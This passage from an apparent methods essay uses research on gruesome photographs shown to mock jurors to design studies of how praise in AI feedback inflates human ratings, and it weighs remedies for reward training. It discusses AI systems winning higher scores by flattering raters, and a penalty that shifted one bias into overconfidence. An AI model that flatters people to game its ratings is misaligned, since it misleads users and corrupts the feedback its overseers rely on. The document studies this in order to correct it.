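A second experiment, with 354 people, produced largely the same results, although the direct difference between colour and black and white was only marginally significant. This time Salerno also varied the strength of the defence's evidence. Without gruesome photographs, participants who were relatively aware of their own bodily sensations convicted less often when the defence was strong. Gruesome photographs, even in black and white, made these participants less sensitive to the strength of the defence. A version that doesn't appear to raise the conviction rate may still affect how people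 use the other evidence.

### A photograph with little bearing on the verdict

*The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) used a civil case in which a driver hit a guardrail, lost a leg to a piece of the rail, and sued the guardrail's manufacturer. Both sides agreed on how the driver had lost the leg, but disagreed about whether the company had knowingly made a component too small to save money. A photograph of the leg could provide almost no evidence about whether it had.

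The researchers recruited 223 people online and excluded 12 who gave the wrong answer when asked which photograph, if any, they had seen. The remaining 211 all read medical testimony describing the injury. They were randomly assigned to see a colour photograph of the leg, the same photograph in black and white, or no photograph. Participants then chose a verdict, and those who found for the driver set damages. Everyone rated how much they agreed with ten inferences from the evidence, five favouring each side, on a seven-point scale. The last questions listed are about disgust, anger, fear, sympathy and sadness, on five-point scales.

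Salerno and Phalen found no significant differences between colour and black and white, so they merged the two groups. Compared with no photograph, seeing the leg raised disgust by 0.48 points. Disgust was the only emotion with a significant indirect effect on the verdict. They then tested a longer chain, in which disgust changes how people assess the evidence and that assessment changes the verdict:

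| Step | Driver's inferences | Company's inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the photograph on disgust | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Change in agreement per point of disgust | +0.35 | −0.19 |
| Change in verdict per point of agreement | +2.24 | −2.76 |
| Indirect effect (95% confidence interval) | 0.35 (0.09 to 0.76) | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.62) |

Each indirect effect is roughly the product of the three numbers above it. Because the verdict has only two values, the last two rows are presumably in log-odds. On that scale, an effect of 0.35 multiplies the odds of finding for the driver by about 1.4, which would turn an even split into 59% to 41%.

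Yet the photograph had no significant total effect on verdicts. The damages figures cover 52 people who had not seen the leg and 101 who had. If a third of the 211 were in the group without the photograph, about 74% of that group found for the driver, compared with 72% of the others. If the estimated indirect effects are right, something else about the photograph must have helped the company by a similar amount, perhaps because some participants resented an attempt to shock them. Alternatively, the estimates may be too large, as in the earlier example where a hidden trait turned effects of 6 and 1 into estimates of 8 and −1.

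The damages do not suggest a stronger wish to punish either. People who had seen the leg awarded an average of $6.0 million, compared with $7.1 million among those who had not, and the difference was not significant.

### Questions on which the photograph is no evidence

One of the ten inferences was that the company knew its component was unsafe. A picture of a leg is no evidence about what a company knew, so people who have seen it and people who have not should, on average, agree with the inference equally. If they do not, the picture has influenced their judgment, and the experimenters can conclude this without knowing whether the inference is true. A change in a verdict is harder to interpret, because in many trials a photograph does help to settle the case.

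This test is strongest when it compares the average agreement of the randomly assigned groups. Salerno and Phalen instead report an effect of the photographs through disgust, which depends on the correlation between disgust and agreement. That correlation could have other causes. For example, a participant who distrusts large companies might be both more disgusted by the injury and more willing to believe that the company knew. Salerno and Phalen also mention a murder-trial study, then in progress, that made the more direct comparison. In that study, seeing the photographs made participants agree more with unrelated prosecution arguments and less with unrelated defence testimony.

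In the grant example, an experimenter could ask the researcher whether moving the aims to the first page would improve the proposal. Praise for the researcher's originality is not evidence about where the aims should go. However, the researcher might infer that a system that can recognise good work also gives good advice, which would be a reason to agree more after the praise.

Asking about something the system did not write avoids this difficulty. After reading the system's feedback, the researcher could rate a colleague's advice on another part of the proposal. If praise from the system raises that rating, the system's apparent competence is an unlikely explanation. Equal ratings with and without praise would show less, because researchers may attribute their pride to the system's feedback and ignore it when judging the colleague's advice.

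### Results that point the other way

In a 2018 meta-analysis, Grady and colleagues found that mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts when shown gruesome photographs than when shown neutral ones. Van Doorn and colleagues describe the effect as small, and report a larger effect when the comparison group saw no images. This matches the pattern in the 2006 experiment.

*The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions* (Bean, 2020) reports two preregistered experiments with mixed results. Participants watched a video of a murder trial in which the defence argued that the victim had killed herself. All of them heard a pathologist describe her wounds. In the first experiment, with 446 people, some also saw a single autopsy photograph for either 30 seconds or about six minutes in total. Neither exposure significantly changed the verdicts, though the longer one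 raised disgust. The second experiment, with 613 people, compared seeing no photograph with seeing one or four, shown for the same total time of just under three minutes.

The table compares the long exposure and the two conditions of the second experiment with their control groups:

| Photographs | Added disgust (five-point scale) | Added guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One, for about 6 minutes | 0.78 | 1.8 percentage points |
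| One, for about 3 minutes | 0.52 | 9.1 percentage points |
| Four, for about 3 minutes | 0.66 | 13.3 percentage points |

Only the increase in guilty verdicts in the last row was statistically significant. The largest rise in disgust came with the smallest rise in convictions, the opposite of what we would expect if disgust were the whole explanation and worked the same way in both experiments. But the margin of error on the 1.8-point increase is about 13 points either way, so the first experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the last row. The table is therefore weak evidence against disgust as the explanation, and the first experiment alone is weak evidence that photographs have no effect.

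Removing colour from gruesome photographs does not always reduce the emotion they cause. In *Disgusted by Gruesome Evidence*, a Leiden University study, Blokker (2015) showed 141 people staged photographs of two murder victims. In a pilot with 21 people, the photographs had seemed more disgusting in colour. In the main study, one victim's photographs caused more disgust in black and white, and the other's caused about the same amount either way. Colour made no difference to how severely participants judged the crimes or to the sentences they chose.

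Some participants had noticed that the actors' eyes looked alive, and Blokker suggests that showing the photographs in black and white may have hidden this and made the scenes more convincing. A stripped text can also have the opposite of the intended effect, so the experimenter needs to measure the rater's state in the main study even if a pilot has already shown the expected difference.

Blokker also told half the participants to suppress their emotions. These participants judged the crimes less severely than the others but reported about as much disgust, so the instruction may have changed only how disgust affected their judgments. A warning to raters might work the same way. However, Blokker measured disgust after the judgments, when participants looked at the photographs again, and some may have stopped suppressing it by then.

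### How well the studies support disgust as a cause

Random assignment gives good evidence that the photographs raised disgust in several of these experiments. The evidence that disgust then changed the verdict is weaker. Nobody randomized disgust, so a hidden trait of the jurors could affect both their disgust and their verdict.

In the 2020 study, people who reported more anger, fear, sadness or sympathy were also more likely to find for the driver. Disgust had a similar association with the verdict, but it stood out because the photograph raised it. People who sided with the driver may simply have reported stronger feelings of every kind about the injury.

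The verdict may instead have influenced the answers about emotion, just as a score can influence reported pride, because Salerno and Phalen list the emotion questions after the verdict, as does Bean's questionnaire. Someone who has just found a company responsible for a severed leg may remember the injury as more disgusting. In the 2020 study's proposed explanation, disgust leads to agreement with the driver's inferences, which leads to the verdict, but the questionnaire lists these in the opposite order. Participants may have agreed with the inferences partly to be consistent with a verdict they had already given.

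Merging the colour and black-and-white groups adds some doubt. Salerno and Phalen had expected black-and-white photographs to eliminate the effects, and merged the groups only after finding no significant difference between them. With about 70 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in verdicts is roughly 15 percentage points, so colour could still have mattered. They would presumably have reported the groups separately if the difference had been significant, and the published confidence intervals do not account for the decision to merge having depended on the data.

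Merging the groups also changed the study's comparison from more versus less emotional pictures, which Salerno's earlier experiments had also compared, to seeing an injury versus reading about it. Reporting each group's results alongside the merged result would show how much the finding depends on the decision to merge.

Excluding people after they have seen the photographs can also make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Bean excluded 27% of participants in the first experiment and 17% in the second for failing checks, some of which asked what photographs they had seen. If squeamish people looked away and then failed such a check, they would be removed from the photograph groups but not from the control group. An additional analysis that included everyone assigned to each group would show whether the exclusions changed the results.

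Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that disgust mediates the effect on decisions about guilt. They give more weight to the three experiments that found this because their samples were more representative and, in Salerno's two, larger. Their quality score does not cover question order or hidden traits that affect both disgust and verdicts. Better sampling solves neither problem, so the three positive results are less conclusive about the cause than their quality scores suggest.

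### What carries over to ratings of AI text

The same design works well for testing AI outputs. Keeping the same criticisms and advice in both versions of the grant feedback corresponds to giving every mock juror the same description of the injuries. The experiment is also much more realistic for raters, who do nearly the same thing when they score feedback in an experiment as when they score it for training. Mock jurors, as Van Doorn and colleagues point out, do not carry the responsibility of deciding a real person's fate.

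The size of the effects does not carry over to text, because most of the experiments used photographs. In the 2006 experiment, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty also varied the written evidence, and detailed descriptions of the wounds changed neither the mock jurors' emotions nor how often they convicted. Van Doorn and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Thompson and Dennison, who added adjectives, vivid verbs and specific details to a written murder case. The vivid version caused more stress among the 128 student participants, but stress did not mediate its effect on their verdicts.

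Another 2004 experiment, described in the University of New South Wales's announcement, did find a large difference between two texts. Of 68 students, 34% of those who read the gruesome version convicted, compared with 14% of those who read the other. But the victim was tortured for more than half an hour in the gruesome version and stabbed in the chest in the other, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts.

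These results do not show that emotional wording in AI outputs is harmless. The mock jurors read about a stranger's injuries, while the grant applicant reads praise of their own ability, and pride may affect judgment differently from disgust. The jurors' disgust also came from a photograph, while their verdict concerned a defendant, so it is fairly easy to find questions on which the photograph has no bearing. Finding such questions is probably harder for the applicant, because their pride comes from the text they are rating.

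Salerno's test of sensitivity to strong evidence may be the most useful part to borrow. An experimenter could write feedback on imaginary proposals, with either a sound or a faulty argument for enlarging the sample, and add praise to half the replies of each kind. Suppose the sound argument scores 10 points higher than the faulty one without praise, but only 4 points higher with it. Unless the praised replies score so close to 100 that there is little room for a difference, the praise has made readers' scores less sensitive to the quality of the advice. The experimenter can conclude this without knowing the correct score for any reply.

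## Interpreting the results and deciding what to do with the ratings

A study of the grant feedback can measure how the praise changes the score, how it changes pride, and what happens to the score when the experimenter holds pride fixed. Each pattern of results supports a different conclusion:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score and pride both change | The praise raises both | Whether pride affects the score at all |
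| Score changes, pride does not | The effect bypasses pride | Whether the cause is lost information, style or a state nobody measured |
| Pride changes, score does not | Pride has little net effect on the score | Whether opposite effects cancel |
| Gap in scores closes when pride is fixed | The effect passes through pride | Whether fixing pride also changed something else |
| Neither changes | Any effect is too small for this study to detect | Whether the study had enough raters and a stripped version that was really less flattering |

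If the score changes but pride does not, the researcher should first check whether the stripped version lost information, such as a compliment that also told the applicant which part to leave alone. If the checkers find nothing missing, a difference in style may have caused the change, which the researcher can test with a hand-edited version that changes only the opening sentence. The praise may also have induced another state, such as relief.

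If raters' pride changes but their scores do not, training is probably safe from this bias, because a reward model learns only from the scores. Salerno and Phalen found this pattern with the photograph of the severed leg, which increased disgust but had no significant overall effect on verdicts. But if pride makes some raters more generous and others stricter, the effects may cancel out in one pool of raters and not in another.

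If holding pride at 5 closes the gap, it should do so by raising the stripped version's score to 65. If the original's score falls to 59 instead, the manipulation has probably done something else, such as making raters suspicious of the praise.

### How many raters each result requires

For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d with a two-sided 5% test requires about

n = 15.7 × (SD / d)²

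raters per group, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. If that is 20 points for the score and 2 points for pride, the example requires:

| Effect to detect | Size | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise on pride | 2 points of pride | 16 per version |
| Praise on the score | 7 points | 128 per version |
| Gap closing from 7 points to 1 | 6 points | 350 in each of four groups |
| Direct effect | 1 point | 6,300 per version |

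The third row needs more raters because it compares two gaps, each with its own random error. Even with 350 raters per group, the margin of error on the remaining gap is about 3 points either way, so the study could show that most of the gap had closed but could not distinguish a direct effect of 1 point from no direct effect.

A null result from a small study does not rule out an effect. With 20 raters per version, the study has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the 7-point effect. If the measured difference is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to 15, which includes both zero and 14 points, twice the real effect.

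To show that an effect is small, the researcher must decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose the limit is 3 points. If the praise truly has no effect, the study needs about 930 raters per version for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and 3.

### Why one output is not enough

The grant study covers many replies, one for each proposal. If a study with hired raters instead shows everyone the same reply, its result applies only to that reply, and praise in another reply may have a different effect.

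Suppose praise raises ratings by 7 points on average, but the effect varies between replies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 256 raters all read versions of one reply, the margin of error on the average effect across replies is about 11 points. Dividing the same raters among 32 replies reduces it to about 5. With only one reply, the margin would stay above about 10 points however many raters were added. The researcher would also not know the size of the margin, because they cannot estimate how much the effect varies between replies from one reply.

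The effects can vary considerably. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, receptive rewording raised ratings far more for replies written by people than for replies written by models. Salerno and Phalen compare four experiments with photographs of injuries in civil cases. The photographs increased either findings of liability or damages in the two experiments that showed a child's whole body, but had mixed results in the two that showed only an injured hand or leg. Salerno and Phalen suggest that the victim's age, the amount of the body shown or the number of photographs might explain the difference, but four experiments are too few to tell.

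### When a feeling is a bad reason for a score

Even when there is strong evidence that an output changed its rating by making the rater feel proud, the score may still be right. Whether it is depends on how the pride affected the rater's judgment and what the rating was for.

One objection to emotional influence is that a feeling can replace attention to the substance. Bandes and Salerno (2015), in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice*, describe how this can happen in court. Anger tends to make people process information less carefully while feeling more certain. Angry jurors may also look for evidence that justifies their anger and dismiss the rest. Sadness, by contrast, is associated with careful processing and uncertainty, so an objection to emotion in general would be too broad.

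Pleasant feelings can also narrow attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of theories of emotion gives the example of a lover who notices none of the beloved's faults. A flattered researcher may likewise fail to notice that advice is weak. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists tactics for influencing someone, including inducing an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. Praise that makes poor feedback seem good would have the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

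### When a feeling is a good reason

A rater's feelings can also reflect real qualities of the output. Mueller (2021) describes a view of emotions as responses to the value of their objects, which people feel for reasons. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, points out that feelings can correct judgment because they sometimes differ from it. A researcher who feels uneasy about fluent, confident feedback may have sensed a contradiction that they can't yet identify.

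The philosopher Michael Brady gives feelings a more limited role in his book *Emotional Insight*, which Monteleone reviews under the same title. He argues that a feeling holds our attention on something and makes us look for reasons, but is not itself evidence. Fear of a lion can stand in for a reason to believe it is dangerous, but once we have noticed its claws and teeth, the fear adds no further support for that belief. If Brady is right, a researcher who feels uneasy should go back to the feedback and base the score on what they find there.

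Monteleone agrees that emotions can prompt useful reflection but doubts that their purpose is understanding. An angry person, for example, is more likely to notice evidence of wrongdoing but may also invent it. So whether a feeling improves a rating depends partly on whether the rater wants an accurate answer and has time to look for one.

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object really has the quality that the emotion represents. In the Encyclopedia's example, fear of a dangerous shark is fitting, but fear of a realistic replica is not, even though the swimmer has good grounds for it. In the grant example, a fitting emotion can still be about something other than the quality of the reply. If the researcher really is an unusually original thinker, pride is fitting, but it concerns the researcher's own work, and an original proposal can receive poor feedback. If the reply warned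 the researcher about a real deadline in time to submit, the worry reflects something useful about the reply, and the reply deserves a higher score.

Sometimes producing a feeling is part of the task. When a bereaved user asks for consoling words, a response without consolation would fail the request, and a reader who feels comforted has direct evidence that the response worked. Unpleasant content can be appropriate for the same reason. In votes on Chatbot Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

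Readers may also be right to prefer criticism that engages with their point of view. If considerate feedback persuades a researcher to recruit more participants and blunt feedback does not, the considerate feedback is more useful. Participants in the experiment by Isley and colleagues expected the person asking for advice to be more likely to listen to the receptive replies, but nobody observed whether the person did.

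### How US courts weigh information against prejudice

Judges face a similar problem when evidence both informs and upsets jurors. *Rule 403* (2013) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court exclude such evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value (its value as proof). The advisory committee's notes define unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision "on an improper basis", which is commonly but not necessarily emotional. An emotional reaction alone therefore doesn't make evidence unfairly prejudicial.

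A large effect on the verdict is not enough to show unfair influence either. An appeals court noted, in a decision published by FindLaw, that highly probative evidence will always hurt the defence, and that this is no ground for excluding it. By the same reasoning, praise that shifts a score by 7 points is not necessarily unfair, since a warning about a fatal flaw in the budget might shift it even more.

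Under the committee's notes, judges may also consider whether the same facts could be proved in another way. In the Supreme Court case *Old Chief v. United States* (FindLaw), the defendant was willing to admit to an earlier conviction, and the Court considered whether jurors should also learn the name of the offence. It held that his admission did not make the name irrelevant, but an alternative can still affect whether relevant evidence is worth its risks. For an AI output, a version stripped of emotional wording is such an alternative. If it contains everything useful in the original, there is little reason to accept the risk of the emotional wording.

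Whether an alternative is good enough depends on the question. Salerno and Phalen describe an Alabama case in which an injured man offered photographs of a construction crane stained with his blood. The defendant argued that a picture without blood would have shown the equipment's condition just as well. The state's supreme court allowed the photographs because they were relevant to damages. Similarly, praise in the grant feedback could be relevant to whether the reply encouraged the researcher to keep going but not to whether its advice would improve the proposal.

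The word "substantially" in Rule 403 favours admitting the evidence. Developers have reason to be stricter, because training can amplify a small, consistent advantage across millions of replies. They can also measure the average effect of some wording, while a judge has to predict its effect on one jury. But measurement does not settle how to weigh information against prejudice. Salerno and Phalen point out that even a judge who knew exactly how informative and how prejudicial a photograph was would still need a way to compare the two. Bandes and Salerno treat the purpose of deliberation as a legal question that psychology can inform but not answer. Similarly, developers have to decide what a rating is supposed to measure.

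### Criteria that need no correct answer

The most useful criterion is whether the rater's state is relevant to the question they were asked. Before seeing the results, the developer can write down whether the suspected state would be a good reason for a different answer. For example, feeling comforted is a good reason to say that a condolence message was consoling, but feeling proud of one's own originality is a poor reason to say that advice would improve a proposal.

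This criterion can mislead when the question is vague. If a developer asks only for "overall quality", one rater may include encouragement and another may leave it out, and neither has made a mistake. A rater can also give a relevant state too much weight, for example by awarding full marks to a message that comforts its reader but gets the dead person's name wrong.

Another criterion, though an imperfect one, is whether the effect persists after a delay. If ratings of the original and the stripped version differ by 7 points on the day but match a week later, the praise probably had a passing influence that researchers would not stand by. However, a bad influence can persist, since a flattered researcher may spend the week finding reasons to admire the feedback. Jones likewise notes that anger can linger after we realise it rested on a mistake. The effect of a helpful response can also fade.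 A warning about today's deadline is of little use next week, and comfort on the day of a funeral was valuable even if the reader has since forgotten it.

After a rater has scored one version, the experimenter can also show them both, mark the differences and ask what score each deserves. If raters who first gave the original a 66 now give both versions 60, they appear to reject the influence of the praise. If they give the original 66 and the other version 59, they appear to endorse it.

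They may instead be defending their first answer. Others may reject the praise because they are embarrassed that it swayed them, even if it gave them useful information. Seeing the texts together can also make the plain version seem colder than it would alone. Half the researchers should therefore read the flattering version first, and the other half should read the plain version first. If the two groups settle on different scores for the same pair of texts, the first reading is probably still influencing them.

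When these criteria disagree, relevance should usually count most, because the other two rely on memory and self-knowledge. If the emotional content also affects answers to questions it isn't relevant to, like those used with mock jurors, that is further evidence of a fault.

### What to do with affected ratings

The table shows what score each remedy would record for the flattering reply, which researchers currently score at 66:

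| Remedy | Recorded score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a stripped version | 59 | Rewriting and checking every output |
| Rate again after a delay | 63, if half the induced pride has faded | A second session, and raters who forget or drop out |
| Ask about substance and tone separately | Unknown until tested | Pride may still raise the score for substance |
| Adjust statistically | 59 or 60 | May remove real quality along with the bias |
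| Keep the rating | 66 | Training continues to reward the praise |

**Rating stripped versions** removes the influence most directly, but the developer has to decide which text to pair with the rating of 59. If the reward model is trained on the stripped text, it gets no examples of praise, so its scores for flattering replies are unreliable. If the developer pairs the 59 with the original text, the reward model learns that praise adds nothing to the score, even when the praise is informative. Stripping is a bad choice for condolence messages because it removes part of what the user wanted.

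Asking raters to score an output again after a delay works better when the output may have made them angry or alarmed than when its value depends on timing. Raters who liked the output may be more willing to return, which would raise the average delayed score for a reason unrelated to the output's quality. Collecting only a delayed score stops raters from sticking to their first answer, but leaves the developer with no immediate score for comparison.

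**Asking separate questions** takes little effort. A developer could ask "How much would following this advice improve your proposal?" and then "How much did you like the tone?" The developer can still use the second answer for tasks in which tone matters. But a researcher who feels proud may give higher answers to both questions, so the developer should test them on both versions. If the scores for substance still differ by 5 points, the separate question has removed only 2 points of the original 7-point difference. The developer also has to choose how much weight to give tone in each kind of task.

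**Statistical adjustment** works on ratings that already exist. A developer could subtract the estimated total effect of 7 points from the rating of every flattering reply, or only the 6 points that pass through pride. The second choice keeps the effect of the researcher's reasonable inferences from the praise, but splitting the effect requires much stronger assumptions. Both figures are averages, so either will be too large for some replies and too small for others.

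On Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena adjusted its rankings for sentiment, emojis and other aspects of style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. In earlier work on style, Arena noted that adjusting for length could penalise real quality, because a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to address this problem.

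**Keeping the rating** is right when the emotional response is part of what the developer wants to measure, as when the AI's task is to console someone. It may also be reasonable when a large study has shown that the effect is too small to matter. Not having a convenient remedy is a weaker reason, because the problem grows as training makes the favoured wording more common.

### Checking the system after a correction

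Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and ran each four times. The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

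Similarly, if a developer penalises praise, the system might stop calling researchers original and start understating the faults in their proposals, which could please the researchers just as much and would be more harmful.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of outputs cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes the trained system worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every output. The difference appears in what the system writes after training. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had succeeded.

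They recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For the grant feedback, the developer should also have people check whether the newly trained system still identifies the small sample and the missing year of fieldwork, and how seriously it treats them. The developer then needs to make stripped versions of the new replies, because the emotional wording that raises their scores may no longer be praise.
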